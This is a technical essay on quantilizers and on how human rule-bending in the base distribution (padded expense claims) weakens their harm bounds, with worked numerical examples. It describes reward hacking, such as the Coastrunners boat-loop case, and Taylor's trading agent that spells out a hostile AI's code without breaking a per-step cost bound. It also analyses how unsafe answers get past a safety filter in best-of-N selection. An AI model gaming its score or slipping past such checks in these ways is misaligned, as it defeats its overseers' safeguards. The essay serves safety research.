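# Borderline acts in a quantilizer's base distribution of human behavior

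## What a quantilizer is and where its base distribution comes from

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from the better-scoring actions a person might take, rather than searching for the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. She wrote it up for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference on artificial intelligence. People leave things out when they give instructions, and a quantilizer makes up for the omissions by staying close to ordinary human conduct. This works less well if that conduct includes harmful acts, such as padding expense claims or driving a little over the speed limit. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than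 something practical to build.

### Why maximizing an incomplete score is risky

The utility score, U, is a number that expresses how good the designer expects an action's results to be. It is explicit but nearly always incomplete. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) collects cases where a program raised its score without doing what its designer intended. One program learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible grew large legs and fell over. Taylor's example, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, is an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

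*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes a general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the score an optimizer maximizes depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

Let f(a) be the true value of action a, and suppose the error in U, |U(a) − f(a)|, averages at most 1 point over the actions people typically take. This bound tightly limits the error on common actions but hardly limits it on rare ones. If people take some action once in 10,000 occasions, its score can be 10,000 points too high without pushing the average error above 1. A maximizer selects the action with the highest score regardless of how common it is, so if a rare action has a hugely inflated score, the maximizer selects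 it.

Language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method that trains chatbots on people's preferences, explains that a learned score can fit its training data well and still be a poor guide once a system optimizes against it, because optimizing changes which answers the system produces. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score, is vulnerable to this when the score is accurate only on typical answers. More optimization does not always hurt, though. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout as optimization gets stronger, even though the score rises in all four cases.

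### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs U and two further ingredients. One is a base distribution, written γ, which gives every action a probability γ(a). The other is a number q between 0 and 1, the fraction of the base distribution to keep. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks all the actions by U.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q, and it discards everything below that point.
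3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to γ.

An action wholly inside the kept part gets probability γ(a)/q, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. Because q is a share of probability, the "top 10%" need not be a tenth of the actions.

Suppose people drive to an airport by four routes, and U is speed. From fastest to slowest, the routes carry 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of drivers. With q = 0.2 the quantilizer keeps the two fastest routes, taking the fastest with probability 0.05/0.2, or 25%, and the next with probability 75%. With q = 0.1 the fastest route fills only half of the kept probability and the next fills the rest, so each gets 50%. At q = 1 the agent imitates people exactly. With q near 0 it always takes the fastest of the four, so it maximizes U only over routes people might take. A fifth route across the runway, which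 no one ever takes, has a base probability of zero and stays at zero for every q. For any q, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and the design's guarantee about harm comes from that cap.

The randomness matters. An older idea, satisficing, has the agent accept any action that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe how this can fail: ask a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, and the first plan it considers may be to make as many as is physically possible, which passes the test. A satisficer might also hand the whole job to a maximizer, since that is a very effective way of getting a good-enough result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, provided that delegating to a maximizer counts as bizarre under γ. (How bizarre it is for a person to hand a task to a powerful optimizer seems less clear now than it did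 in 2015.)

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare the procedure to picking an apple at random from a large heap. If one apple is rotten, the pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has vouched for any single apple. Hard optimization might instead leave only bad apples to pick from. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where "trusted" distributions come from, which is the difficult part when the distribution is of human actions.

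### Taylor's answer, and her warning

Taylor suggested basing the distribution on human behavior. As MIRI summarizes her paper, the base distribution γ could, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it, and the resulting agent would behave like a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function U directs the agent toward good results, possibly by novel means, while γ directs it toward safer and more predictable strategies. In MIRI's example, an agent tasked with curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A carelessly specified U might give that plan a high score, but if the plan is very improbable under γ, the quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it.

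The argument depends heavily on harmful actions being bizarre. γ contains information only about how common an action is, not whether it is right. Spreading a second disease is rare and terrible, so a distribution over human actions offers protection against it. Padding an expense claim is wrong but not bizarre, so it appears in γ as often as people do it.

MIRI cautions that quantilization depends strongly on how one specifies the action distribution, γ. It also reports two weaknesses that Taylor identified. Ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in scenarios where "ordinary" actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers. They want a γ such that a random action from its top 1% will probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution is still safe.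 It is difficult to meet both demands on hard tasks, because a distribution that is safe to sample from may have no action good enough in its top 1%.

Another part of the same research agenda criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's goals from behavior, for assuming that people optimize for a reward, when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". The criticism also matters for quantilizers, though it isn't directed at them, because sampling from human actions is safe only if the immoral ones are rare or do little harm.

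Jermyn (2022) points out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that nobody knows how to write down a trusted base distribution γ explicitly. The natural substitute is a generative model, which learns from examples of human action to produce more like them. Jermyn observes that even a request for the plan of a good person could go wrong, because the model may produce the plan of someone who isn't so good but believes they are. A commenter on the post expected the statistical downside of selecting harder to be fairly unimportant, and worried more about training distributions that were never safe.

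### Three things "human behavior" can mean

"Human behavior" can mean three different things here. The first is how often people actually take each action in a given situation, including when nobody sees them. The second is a set of recorded demonstrations, which is a finite sample of that behavior and depends on whom somebody chose to record and when. The third is a model's predictions, which are estimates that a learning program has fitted to the sample.

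If the base distribution γ weights each action by how likely people are to perform it, γ refers to the real frequencies. Carey, who built small quantilizers for computer games, points out that in experiments the agent has only samples from the base distribution and learns only an approximation of the distribution it is supposed to follow. Either step can invalidate the theoretical guarantee. The samples can differ greatly from the real frequencies. For Mountain Car, a game about a car stuck between two hills, the "human" data consisted of 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.

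Small samples can also miss rare acts. If people commit some violation once in 1,000 occasions, a set of 380 independent recordings (the number of games in Carey's pinball data) has about a 68% chance of containing no examples of it. Records can also make violations look acceptable. A false expense claim that the auditor missed looks the same in the file as a correct one, so anyone who treats the file as a collection of approved conduct will learn from the false claim too.

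A model of human behavior may give some probability to actions that no person would take. A very accurate model can also be a problem. If it models one person in one situation, it might predict a single action with near certainty. Both γ and its top tenth would then consist almost entirely of that action, so ranking actions by U would make little difference. A quantilizer therefore needs variety in γ, which can come from pooling many people or occasions, or from the model's own uncertainty. Variety that comes from the model's uncertainty partly reflects the model rather than human behavior.

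### Correct, stretched and false claims

Suppose an employer pays for dinners with clients, and an agent files the claims, with U equal to the money it recovers. One employee has dinner with a client and correctly claims the amount on the receipt. Another stretches the rule by claiming a dinner with an old friend who happens to work for a client, where they talked business for five minutes. A third files a false claim by taking the family out and writing a client's name on the form.

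The false claim is a violation, an act that breaks a prohibition. The stretched claim is a borderline act, one that lies close to a prohibition. An act can be borderline because it narrowly complies with a clear rule, like a claim for $59.90 when the employer requires receipts from $60. It can also be borderline because two honest auditors might disagree about whether it is allowed, as with the old friend.

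The hidden cost c(a) of an act is the harm that U leaves out, so the act's true value is U(a) − c(a). Here U counts only the money recovered, so c includes the employer's loss on a claim it should not have paid, the extra audits, and the lost trust. The hidden cost is zero for the correct claim and never negative for any act, which assumes that U can overrate an act but never underrate it.

An act can violate a rule without having a hidden cost, or the reverse. A claim filed a day late breaks a rule but may harm nobody, while an extravagant client dinner may be within the rules and still be a waste. For borderline acts, it is often unclear whether the hidden cost is zero, small, or about as large as that of a violation. Somebody has to make a judgment about the rule and its purpose, because counting the borderline acts doesn't settle this.

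A fixed population makes it possible to do sums with these terms. Imagine 1,000 acts, all equally likely under γ, so that each has a base probability of 0.1%:

| Group | Number of acts | Share of γ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | 700 | 70% | Dinner with a client, true amount |
| Borderline | 250 | 25% | Dinner with a friend who works for a client |
| Violation | 50 | 5% | Family dinner under a client's name |

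The contamination of γ is the share of harmful acts in the distribution from which the agent selects. It is 5% if only violations count as harmful and 30% if every borderline act counts as well. These numbers are invented and deliberately round.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps 100 of these acts, chosen entirely by U. Here U is the money recovered, which is also the usual reason people stretch or fake a claim. This raises two questions. The first is whether the 250 and the 50 make up about the same share of the chosen acts as they do of γ, or a much larger one. The second is whether a designer can improve matters by changing γ beforehand, either by removing acts that someone has flagged or by giving less weight to acts near a prohibition.

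## What the cost bound guarantees when people already break rules

A selection rule's density cap is the largest factor by which it can raise any action's probability. For a quantilizer, the cap is 1/q, or ten at q = 0.1. The cap limits how many of the 250 borderline acts and 50 violations can end up in the chosen tenth, and it also limits expected harm.

### From a cap on probabilities to a bound on harm

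Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Under the cap, every action satisfies

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of acting as people do, which means sampling from γ. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

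The inequality holds for every non-negative c, including harms the designer never thought of, so nobody has to know c. But the guarantee is only relative to the average harm people's acts do. If that average is $10 of unmeasured harm, the bound at q = 0.1 is $100, and somebody still has to decide whether $100 is acceptable.

The bound can also be much higher than the real worst case. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses a measure called conditional value at risk, which averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. This equals the worst average possible if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. A quantilizer has the same cap with q in place of α, so the most harm it can do on average is the average hidden cost of the costliest fraction q of γ. Suppose 5% of acts do $100 of harm each and the rest do none. The average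 harm is $5, so at q = 0.01 the 1/q bound is $500, although no act does more than $100 of harm.

### Why no rule with the same guarantee scores higher

A designer might hope for a cleverer rule that offers the same protection and gets better scores. Taylor proved that there isn't one.

She shows that any rule with the guarantee must obey the cap. Suppose a rule gives some act a* more than γ(a*)/q. Suppose also that the hidden cost is 1/γ(a*) for that act and zero for every other act. People then incur an expected cost of exactly 1, while the rule incurs P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q and so breaks the guarantee. If people never take a*, its hidden cost can be arbitrarily large without affecting the average under γ, so the rule has no guarantee at all. Carey points out that many methods that mix imitation with optimization exceed the cap. An agent that picks the single action with the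 best weighted sum of score and human-likeness puts all its probability on that action, and if there are a great many possible actions, the base probability of any one is close to zero.

A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under the cap. It gives the best act as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total is 1. In the airport example with q = 0.2, the caps on the two fastest routes are 25% and 75%, which add up to 100%, so any other permitted rule has to send some trips down a slower road.

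The proof relies heavily on the guarantee covering every possible cost function c. Its first step uses a strange cost function that puts all the harm on a single act. A designer who knows roughly where the harm lies, such as on false claims, can do better, for instance by changing γ.

The best rule also depends on what is assumed about the error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on the score's average squared error under the base distribution. They prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical size, and that another rule, which holds back more where the score is uncertain, is optimal and does not degrade with more samples. They also prove that no method can entirely avoid the loss. The unavoidable part grows with the square root of the product of the average squared error and a "coverage" number, which measures how far the behavior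 one hopes to match departs from the base distribution. For a quantilizer, the coverage number is 1/q.

### Harm that is already common

Let the hidden cost c be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so if people break the rule with probability β, the quantilizer breaks it with probability at most β/q.

| How often people do it (β) | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
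|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | none |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | none |
| 3 in 10 | none | none |

When β is at least as large as q, the bound β/q is at least 100% and so limits nothing. This hardly matters for bizarre catastrophes, because their β is tiny, but it matters a lot for padded expense claims. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a distribution whose top 1% would probably solve the task, but at q = 0.01 the bound allows any violation that people commit once in 100 occasions to become certain.

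By the same formula, q must be at least β/t to guarantee that the chance of a violation stays within a tolerance t. With β at 5% and a tolerance of 10%, the smallest q that works is 0.5, which means the agent picks at random from the better-scoring half of what people do. With a tolerance below 5%, no q works, because even exact imitation breaks the rule 5% of the time.

Assuming a limit on the squared error doesn't help here. If a share β of acts each do harm h, the root-mean-square error is h√β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the quantilizer's expected harm is then at most h√(β/q). This equals h, the full harm of a violation, when β = q, so this bound also gives no protection once β reaches q.

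*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the contrast between rare and common harm with a text generator that has three possible answers. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack with a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but it has features that the score wrongly rewards. The answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so a maximizer always returns the hack. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns the hack 20% of the time and the best answer 80% of the time. Its average acceptability is 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the maximizer and 0.74 for the original generator.

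If the hack is instead five times as common, at 10%, and the two ordinary answers split the other 90% evenly, the same quantilizer returns only the hack. Its average acceptability falls to 0.40, while plain imitation averages about 0.72. The score hasn't changed, and it still correlates positively with acceptability across the whole distribution.

This is a different problem from the one quantilizers address. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it, and *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of it. Quantilizers are a response to the "extremal" form, in which the score fails in unusual cases, far from those where it was reliable. A padded claim is a familiar case, and the score is wrong there too. *Embedded Agency* warns against assuming that solving some of the forms solves the rest.

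### The thousand claims at different values of q

Go back to the 1,000 expense claims. Suppose a correct claim recovers $60, a stretched claim $80 and a false claim $120. Suppose also that a stretched claim does $20 of hidden harm and a false one $100. True values are then $60, $60 and $20. (These figures are invented too.)

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps 100 acts. It takes all 50 false claims, since they score highest, and fills the other 50 places with stretched claims, leaving no clearly permitted acts. Violations rise tenfold, from 5% to 50%, which is the largest increase the bound allows. Borderline acts only double, from 25% to 50%, because the false claims take up the other half.

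| q | Permitted | Borderline | Violations | Average score U | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | $68 | $10 | $58 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | $76 | $20 | $56 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 83% | 17% | $87 | $33 | $53 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | $120 | $100 | $20 |

The only measure the designer can see improves with each row of the table, while the true value falls. At q = 0.3, an auditor who looked only for false claims would find that 17% of claims are false and might not notice that all the rest are stretched. The hidden cost equals the 1/q bound ($10 divided by q) down to q = 0.3. Below that, it is less than the bound but still equals the exact worst case, which is the average cost over the costliest fraction q of the base distribution.

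These results depend on false claims having the highest scores. If the score is unrelated to rule-breaking, the chosen 100 will contain on average 70 permitted acts, 25 borderline acts and 5 violations, the same shares as in γ. If permitted acts score highest, perhaps because any amount that an auditor queries is deducted from the score, all 100 will be permitted. The share of violations can therefore be 50%, 5% or zero, even though the base distribution, q and the bound are the same in all three cases.

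The general relation is

share of violations among the chosen acts = β × (fraction of violations that reach the top q) / q.

Suppose 5% of the actions in the base distribution break rules. If a tenth of those violations fall in the top tenth of actions, selecting from the top tenth leaves the rate at 5%. If a fifth do, the rate doubles to 10%, and if all of them do, it rises tenfold to 50%.

Rule-breaking is probably often linked to higher scores, since people mostly break rules to gain something, and a designer may well be scoring that same thing. The link could still be weak. For example, someone who adds $5 to a taxi receipt breaks the rule, but the claim ranks far below an honest one for a $300 flight. The strength of the link depends on how large the gain from cheating is compared with the ordinary spread of honest scores, which has to be measured for each rule.

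### What a good teacher may leave out

Carey works with hidden reward instead of hidden cost. An act's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where I(a) is whatever the score leaves out. A negative I is a hidden cost, but I can also be positive, which makes the act better than its score. Human behavior demonstrates I "k-adequately" if the average of I over what people do is at least −k. A smaller k means that people set a better example. In the expense population, k is $10.

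Carey's reason for the condition is that a designer can convey a requirement either by including it in the score or by demonstrating it. Good teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Routine rule-bending is close to a counterexample. People tend not to mention a dodge that everybody uses, because they no longer notice it or would rather not admit to it. So the habit that puts stretched claims into γ can also keep them out of the score. The condition can still hold formally if k is large enough, but the guarantee weakens as k grows, and a designer who hasn't noticed the rule-bending will probably underestimate k.

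Carey then works out which strategy has the best guaranteed performance, given only U, γ and k. The answer depends on how good or bad hidden rewards can get. Below, b is a fixed amount, zero or more.

| Hidden reward of any one act | Best guarantee comes from | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most b, with no lower limit | Quantilizing | Average U of chosen acts − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
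| At least −b, with no upper limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever is higher | Highest U − b, or average U under γ − k |
| No limit either way | Exact imitation | Average U under γ − k |

Taylor's original setting is the top row with b = 0, where acts can only be worse than they look. If hidden benefits are possible, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose 90% of what people do has a hidden benefit of $10 and the other 10% has a hidden cost of $90. These average to zero, so k is zero and people's behavior looks harmless on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might still choose only from the harmful tenth and lose $90 every time, which is the b(1 − q)/q term in the formula.

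In the middle row, no act can do more than a fixed amount of hidden damage. A maximizer can then lose at most b, and an imitator can lose at most k on average. Quantilizing is in effect a blend of the two, and its guarantee can't be stronger than the better of theirs.

If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from γ is dangerous. A strategy that differs from γ must take some act more often than people do and another less often. Suppose the first act has an enormous hidden cost and the second an enormous hidden benefit, balanced so that the average under γ stays the same. People's behavior still passes the test, but the strategy's expected loss can be as large as you like.

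This last case is close to a weakness MIRI reports, involving ordinary actions with extreme expected utility. Small acts may have huge consequences through long chains of cause and effect, with the good roughly cancelling the bad across everything people do. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that used to offset it. Carey considers the no-limit case the right model for an agent with a fully general, autonomous job, and regards the top row as an open question even for narrower tasks.

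Imitation can also be the better choice in Taylor's own setting. Moving from imitation to a quantilizer raises the average score by some amount, and it raises the worst-case hidden cost by k(1/q − 1). Quantilizing has the better guarantee only if the gain in score is larger. In the expense example at q = 0.1, the score rises by $32 and the worst case by $90, so imitation is well ahead, with a guarantee of $58 against zero. If people's hidden harm averaged $1 instead of $10, the worst case would rise by only $9 and the quantilizer would have the better guarantee. Common violations raise k, so they favor imitation, or at least a large q. (Carey's own experiments followed the theory only loosely: quantilizing did best in a task where it had no guarantee.)

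### Repeated decisions

So far the agent has made one choice, but an agent that files expense claims makes hundreds. Quantilizing each choice separately can give very different results from quantilizing the whole series.

In Taylor's example, a player plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount. Suppose γ makes every number equally likely and q = 1/8. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a single decision picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Under γ, only 1 pair in 64 has both numbers that high. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the separate agent incurs 64 times the cost of γ, while the joint agent incurs 8 times, the most the bound allows.

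Making n separate choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/q)^n. Rigter and colleagues handle the same issue by capping the product of the factors over all steps. If a quantilizer had to keep the total factor at 10 over 20 claims, each claim could have a factor of only about 1.12. That means a q of about 0.89, at which the quantilizer does little more than imitate.

The ordinary bound still holds when the harm of a series is the sum of the harms of its parts. For example, if each false claim costs the employer only its own amount, a year of separate choices at q = 0.1 costs at most ten times as much as a year of human claims. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to many-step decisions under a similar assumption, with an unknown penalty at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time.

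But some harm comes from several acts combined. An employer might excuse one false claim as carelessness but treat three in a row as fraud. If people file false claims 5% of the time and each claim is independent, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 8,000. The quantilizer in the worked example files a false claim half the time, so its probability is 1 in 8. That is a thousand times the human figure, although each single choice stays within the tenfold cap. In practice, someone who fakes one claim is more likely to fake the next, so the human figure would be higher and the ratio smaller.

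Taylor gives a more extreme case to show why assuming additive harm can be dangerous. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and γ makes the two equally likely. Another computer records the trades as a string of ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the string as a program. An agent could spell out the code of a hostile AI without making any trade less than 50% likely under γ. Under the additive assumption, this would look at most twice as costly as random trading. Taylor adds that separate quantilizing wouldn't produce this outcome and that, intuitively, separate quantilizing is usually not dangerous. She was looking for an assumption about costs that would permit separate quantilizing but rule out the hostile code.

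### When every high-scoring act is costly

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, classified quantilizer failures by how each act's score relates to its hidden cost. In the most hopeless case, every high-scoring act has a high hidden cost, so no choice of q helps. Armstrong blames the score for this rather than the quantilizer.

Even with a reasonable score, q can be so large that the quantilizer keeps too many mediocre acts to achieve much, or so small that every act it keeps is harmful. Ideally, a broad group of acts scores well and does little harm, and the cut-off falls within that group. The expense population has no such group at the top. Its harmless acts all recover $60, so any cut-off that raises the average score does so by keeping a larger share of stretched and false claims.

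Armstrong also considered a variant that picks among all acts that score within some percentage of the best, however common they are. This variant is less likely to include mediocre acts and more likely to keep only costly ones. In the expense example, every act within 10% of the best score is a false claim.

Another of his suggestions, making sure that a safe act can reach a near-perfect score, seems more useful here. He imagines an AI whose utility stops rising after one paperclip and that has the steel and simple machinery to make one nearby. If one safe plan reaches the cap, there are probably many similar plans, and a quantilizer is likely to choose one of them. For the expense agent, this would mean capping the score at $60 per claim. All 1,000 acts would then tie, and a random pick among them would be a violation 5% of the time. The cap would stop the quantilizer from amplifying violations,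 but it would leave the original 5% in place and give up any improvement on what people already do.

### How many corrupted states a quantilizer can tolerate

The results so far compare a quantilizer with its base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates how far a quantilizing agent can fall short of the best possible agent. The agent acts in a world of N states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. It observes the wrong reward in at most m of these states, and in the worst case it observes a high reward where the true reward is zero. The paper's example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

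The agent explores until it has seen every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that good states are plentiful: for any δ, no more than a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold, and at most m of them are corrupt, so the agent's expected true reward is at least

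δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

With the best choice, δ = 1 − √(m/N), the agent falls short of a perfectly informed one by at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))² per step, or about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt. Agents that simply optimize can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

The square root makes the bound deteriorate quickly as corruption becomes common. At 5%, the share of violations in the expense population, the possible shortfall is about 0.40. At 30%, the share if borderline acts count too, it is about 0.80. At 5% the best threshold keeps as little as 22% of the states, and in the worst case 22% of those are corrupt. (These states are equally likely picks and not weighted by human behavior, but the counting is the same.)

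Everitt and colleagues also tested their quantilizing agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. With the threshold at 0.8, the value their formula gives for one corrupt tile in 25, the agent's average true reward was 0.77 with four goal tiles and only 0.05 with one. A standard Q-learning agent got 0.03 or less in every version because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent's results varied a lot between runs, as expected, since it picks a tile and stays on it.

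The bound gets much weaker if the agent cannot stay in one place and collect reward. The agent then has to choose between whole courses of action, and Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling at random from the ones that score best. If one corrupt state gives a high reward and there are many ways to reach it, most of the top-scoring courses may lead there, and a random choice among them offers little protection. They address this by making sure that the options draw their reward from different states. A quantilizer over human actions has no such safeguard. If employees have found forty ways to fake a dinner claim, all forty are in γ, and their probabilities add up.

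## What filtering and reweighting the base distribution do in theory

An employer who knows of forty ways to fake a dinner claim can try to remove them from γ before the quantilizer selects anything. Filtering means deleting the acts that a person or program has flagged and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Reweighting keeps every act but multiplies its base probability by a weight, which might be small for acts near a prohibition. Both change the distribution the agent selects from, and therefore how much protection the 1/q guarantee gives.

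### The guarantee after filtering

Suppose the flagged acts make up a share δ of γ. Each surviving act's probability rises from γ(a) to γ(a)/(1 − δ). A quantilizer run on the survivors can raise it by a further factor of up to 1/q, so relative to the original γ,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / (q(1 − δ)).

At q = 0.1, a filter that removes 23% of γ (δ = 0.23) raises the density cap from 10 to about 13. The designer can bring the cap back to exactly 1/q by keeping the top q/(1 − δ) of what remains, here about 13% instead of 10%.

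Multiplying by the hidden cost and adding up, as in the unfiltered proof, gives

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/(q(1 − δ))) · Σ γ(a)c(a), summed over the surviving acts only.

So the filter raises the multiplier but also removes some harm from the sum. With q fixed, the bound on a given type of harm improves if the filter removes more than a share δ of that harm, and worsens if it removes less. If a filter deletes 23% of all acts and 90% of the harm from false claims, the bound on that harm falls by a factor of 7.7.

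But suppose some claim forms also reveal a client's confidential travel plans, a harm nobody has thought about. A filter built to catch false claims might remove none of that harm, in which case the bound on it rises by 30%. Keeping the top 13% of survivors limits this harm, like every other, to ten times the human level again. It therefore makes sense to use the filter to reduce harms the designer can recognize and the density cap to limit any the designer misses.

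### Filtering the thousand claims

A fairly good filter applied to the same 1,000 expense claims might catch 90% of the false claims and 60% of the stretched ones, and wrongly flag 5% of the clearly permitted ones. That would leave 5 violations, 100 borderline acts and 665 permitted acts, or 770 in all.

Without a filter, the top tenth was half false claims and half stretched ones. With the filter, the top tenth has 77 acts, made up of all 5 remaining false claims (6.5%) and 72 stretched ones (93.5%). The share of violations falls by a factor of almost eight, while the share of borderline acts nearly doubles, even though the filter removed most of them. Stretched claims have the next-highest scores, and the 100 that survive are more than enough to fill the rest of the top tenth.

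A somewhat better filter wouldn't change this. No clearly permitted act gets into the top tenth until the filter catches about 72% of the borderline acts. If it catches 98% of them, only 5 remain, and about 85% of the top tenth is clearly permitted.

| Procedure | Permitted | Borderline | Violations | Density cap | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, top 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10 | $60 | $40 |
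| Filter, then top 10% | 0% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 13 | $25 | $57 |
| Filter, then top 13% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 10 | $24 | $58 |
| Filter catching 98% of borderline acts, then top 10% | 85% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 15 | $9 | $57 |
| Top 10%, then filter | 0% | 80% | 20% | 40 | $36 | $52 |
| Filter, then imitate (q = 1) | 86% | 13% | 0.6% | 1.3 | $3 | $60 |

The stricter filter cuts the hidden cost from $25 to $9 but leaves the true value at $57, because in these invented figures a stretched claim has the same true value as an honest one, $60. If a stretched claim had a hidden cost of $50 instead of $20, the true value would be $29 with the ordinary filter and $55 with the stricter one. Whether borderline acts are worth filtering out therefore depends on how harmful they are.

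Imitating the filtered distribution has the highest true value in the table, because extra score here comes only from stretching or faking claims. That wouldn't be true if honest claims differed in quality and the score reflected the difference.

A strong guarantee also requires a filter that misses very few violations. Let κ be the fraction of the filtered distribution that consists of violations, here 5/770, or 0.65%. The chance that the quantilizer commits a violation is at most κ/q, which is 6.5% at q = 0.1. To get this bound below 1%, the filter would have to catch about 98.5% of the false claims, if nothing else about it changed.

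### Filtering after selection

The designer could instead select first and filter afterward. The top tenth of the original 1,000 acts holds 50 false claims and 50 stretched ones. The filter then removes 45 of the false claims and 30 of the stretched ones, leaving 5 and 20. A random pick from the remaining acts is a violation 20% of the time, and each of the 25 is now 40 times as likely as it was under γ.

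The filter misses the same five false claims in either order, but fewer other acts remain alongside them when it runs after selection. Only 25% of the top tenth survives the filter, compared with 77% of γ as a whole, because the kinds of acts it flags tend to score highly. In general, the cap is 1/q divided by the share of the selected acts that survive, so it gets very large when the filter rejects most of them.

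Whether it filters before or after selection, the agent ends up picking at random among unflagged acts above some cut-off score, so the order matters only because it moves the cut-off. Filtering first and then keeping the top 3.2% of the remaining acts would give the same 25 acts. An agent that draws from the top tenth and redraws whenever an act is flagged is also filtering after selection, and its density cap is 40, even if its designer set q = 0.1 and expects a cap of 10.

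### When the filter lets something through

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a common way of running language models, in which the system draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned score. The paper distinguishes contamination, here the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter, from amplification, the further rise in that share when the system picks the highest scorer.

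Best-of-N is closely related to quantilizing. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), if there are no ties, it multiplies an answer's base probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. F is close to 1 for the best answers, so the density cap is N, and best-of-10 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Each extra draw raises the best-of-N cap, but a quantilizer's cap stays the same however many samples a designer uses to approximate the quantilizer.

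Wachi and colleagues bound the chance of failure for a fixed N. Pick any threshold t. Let A be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system then returns an unsafe answer with probability at least

(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N.

This is the probability that at least one unsafe draw scores above t and no safe draw does. The opposite event, in which at least one safe draw scores above t and no unsafe draw does, gives a matching upper bound. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the failure probability is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

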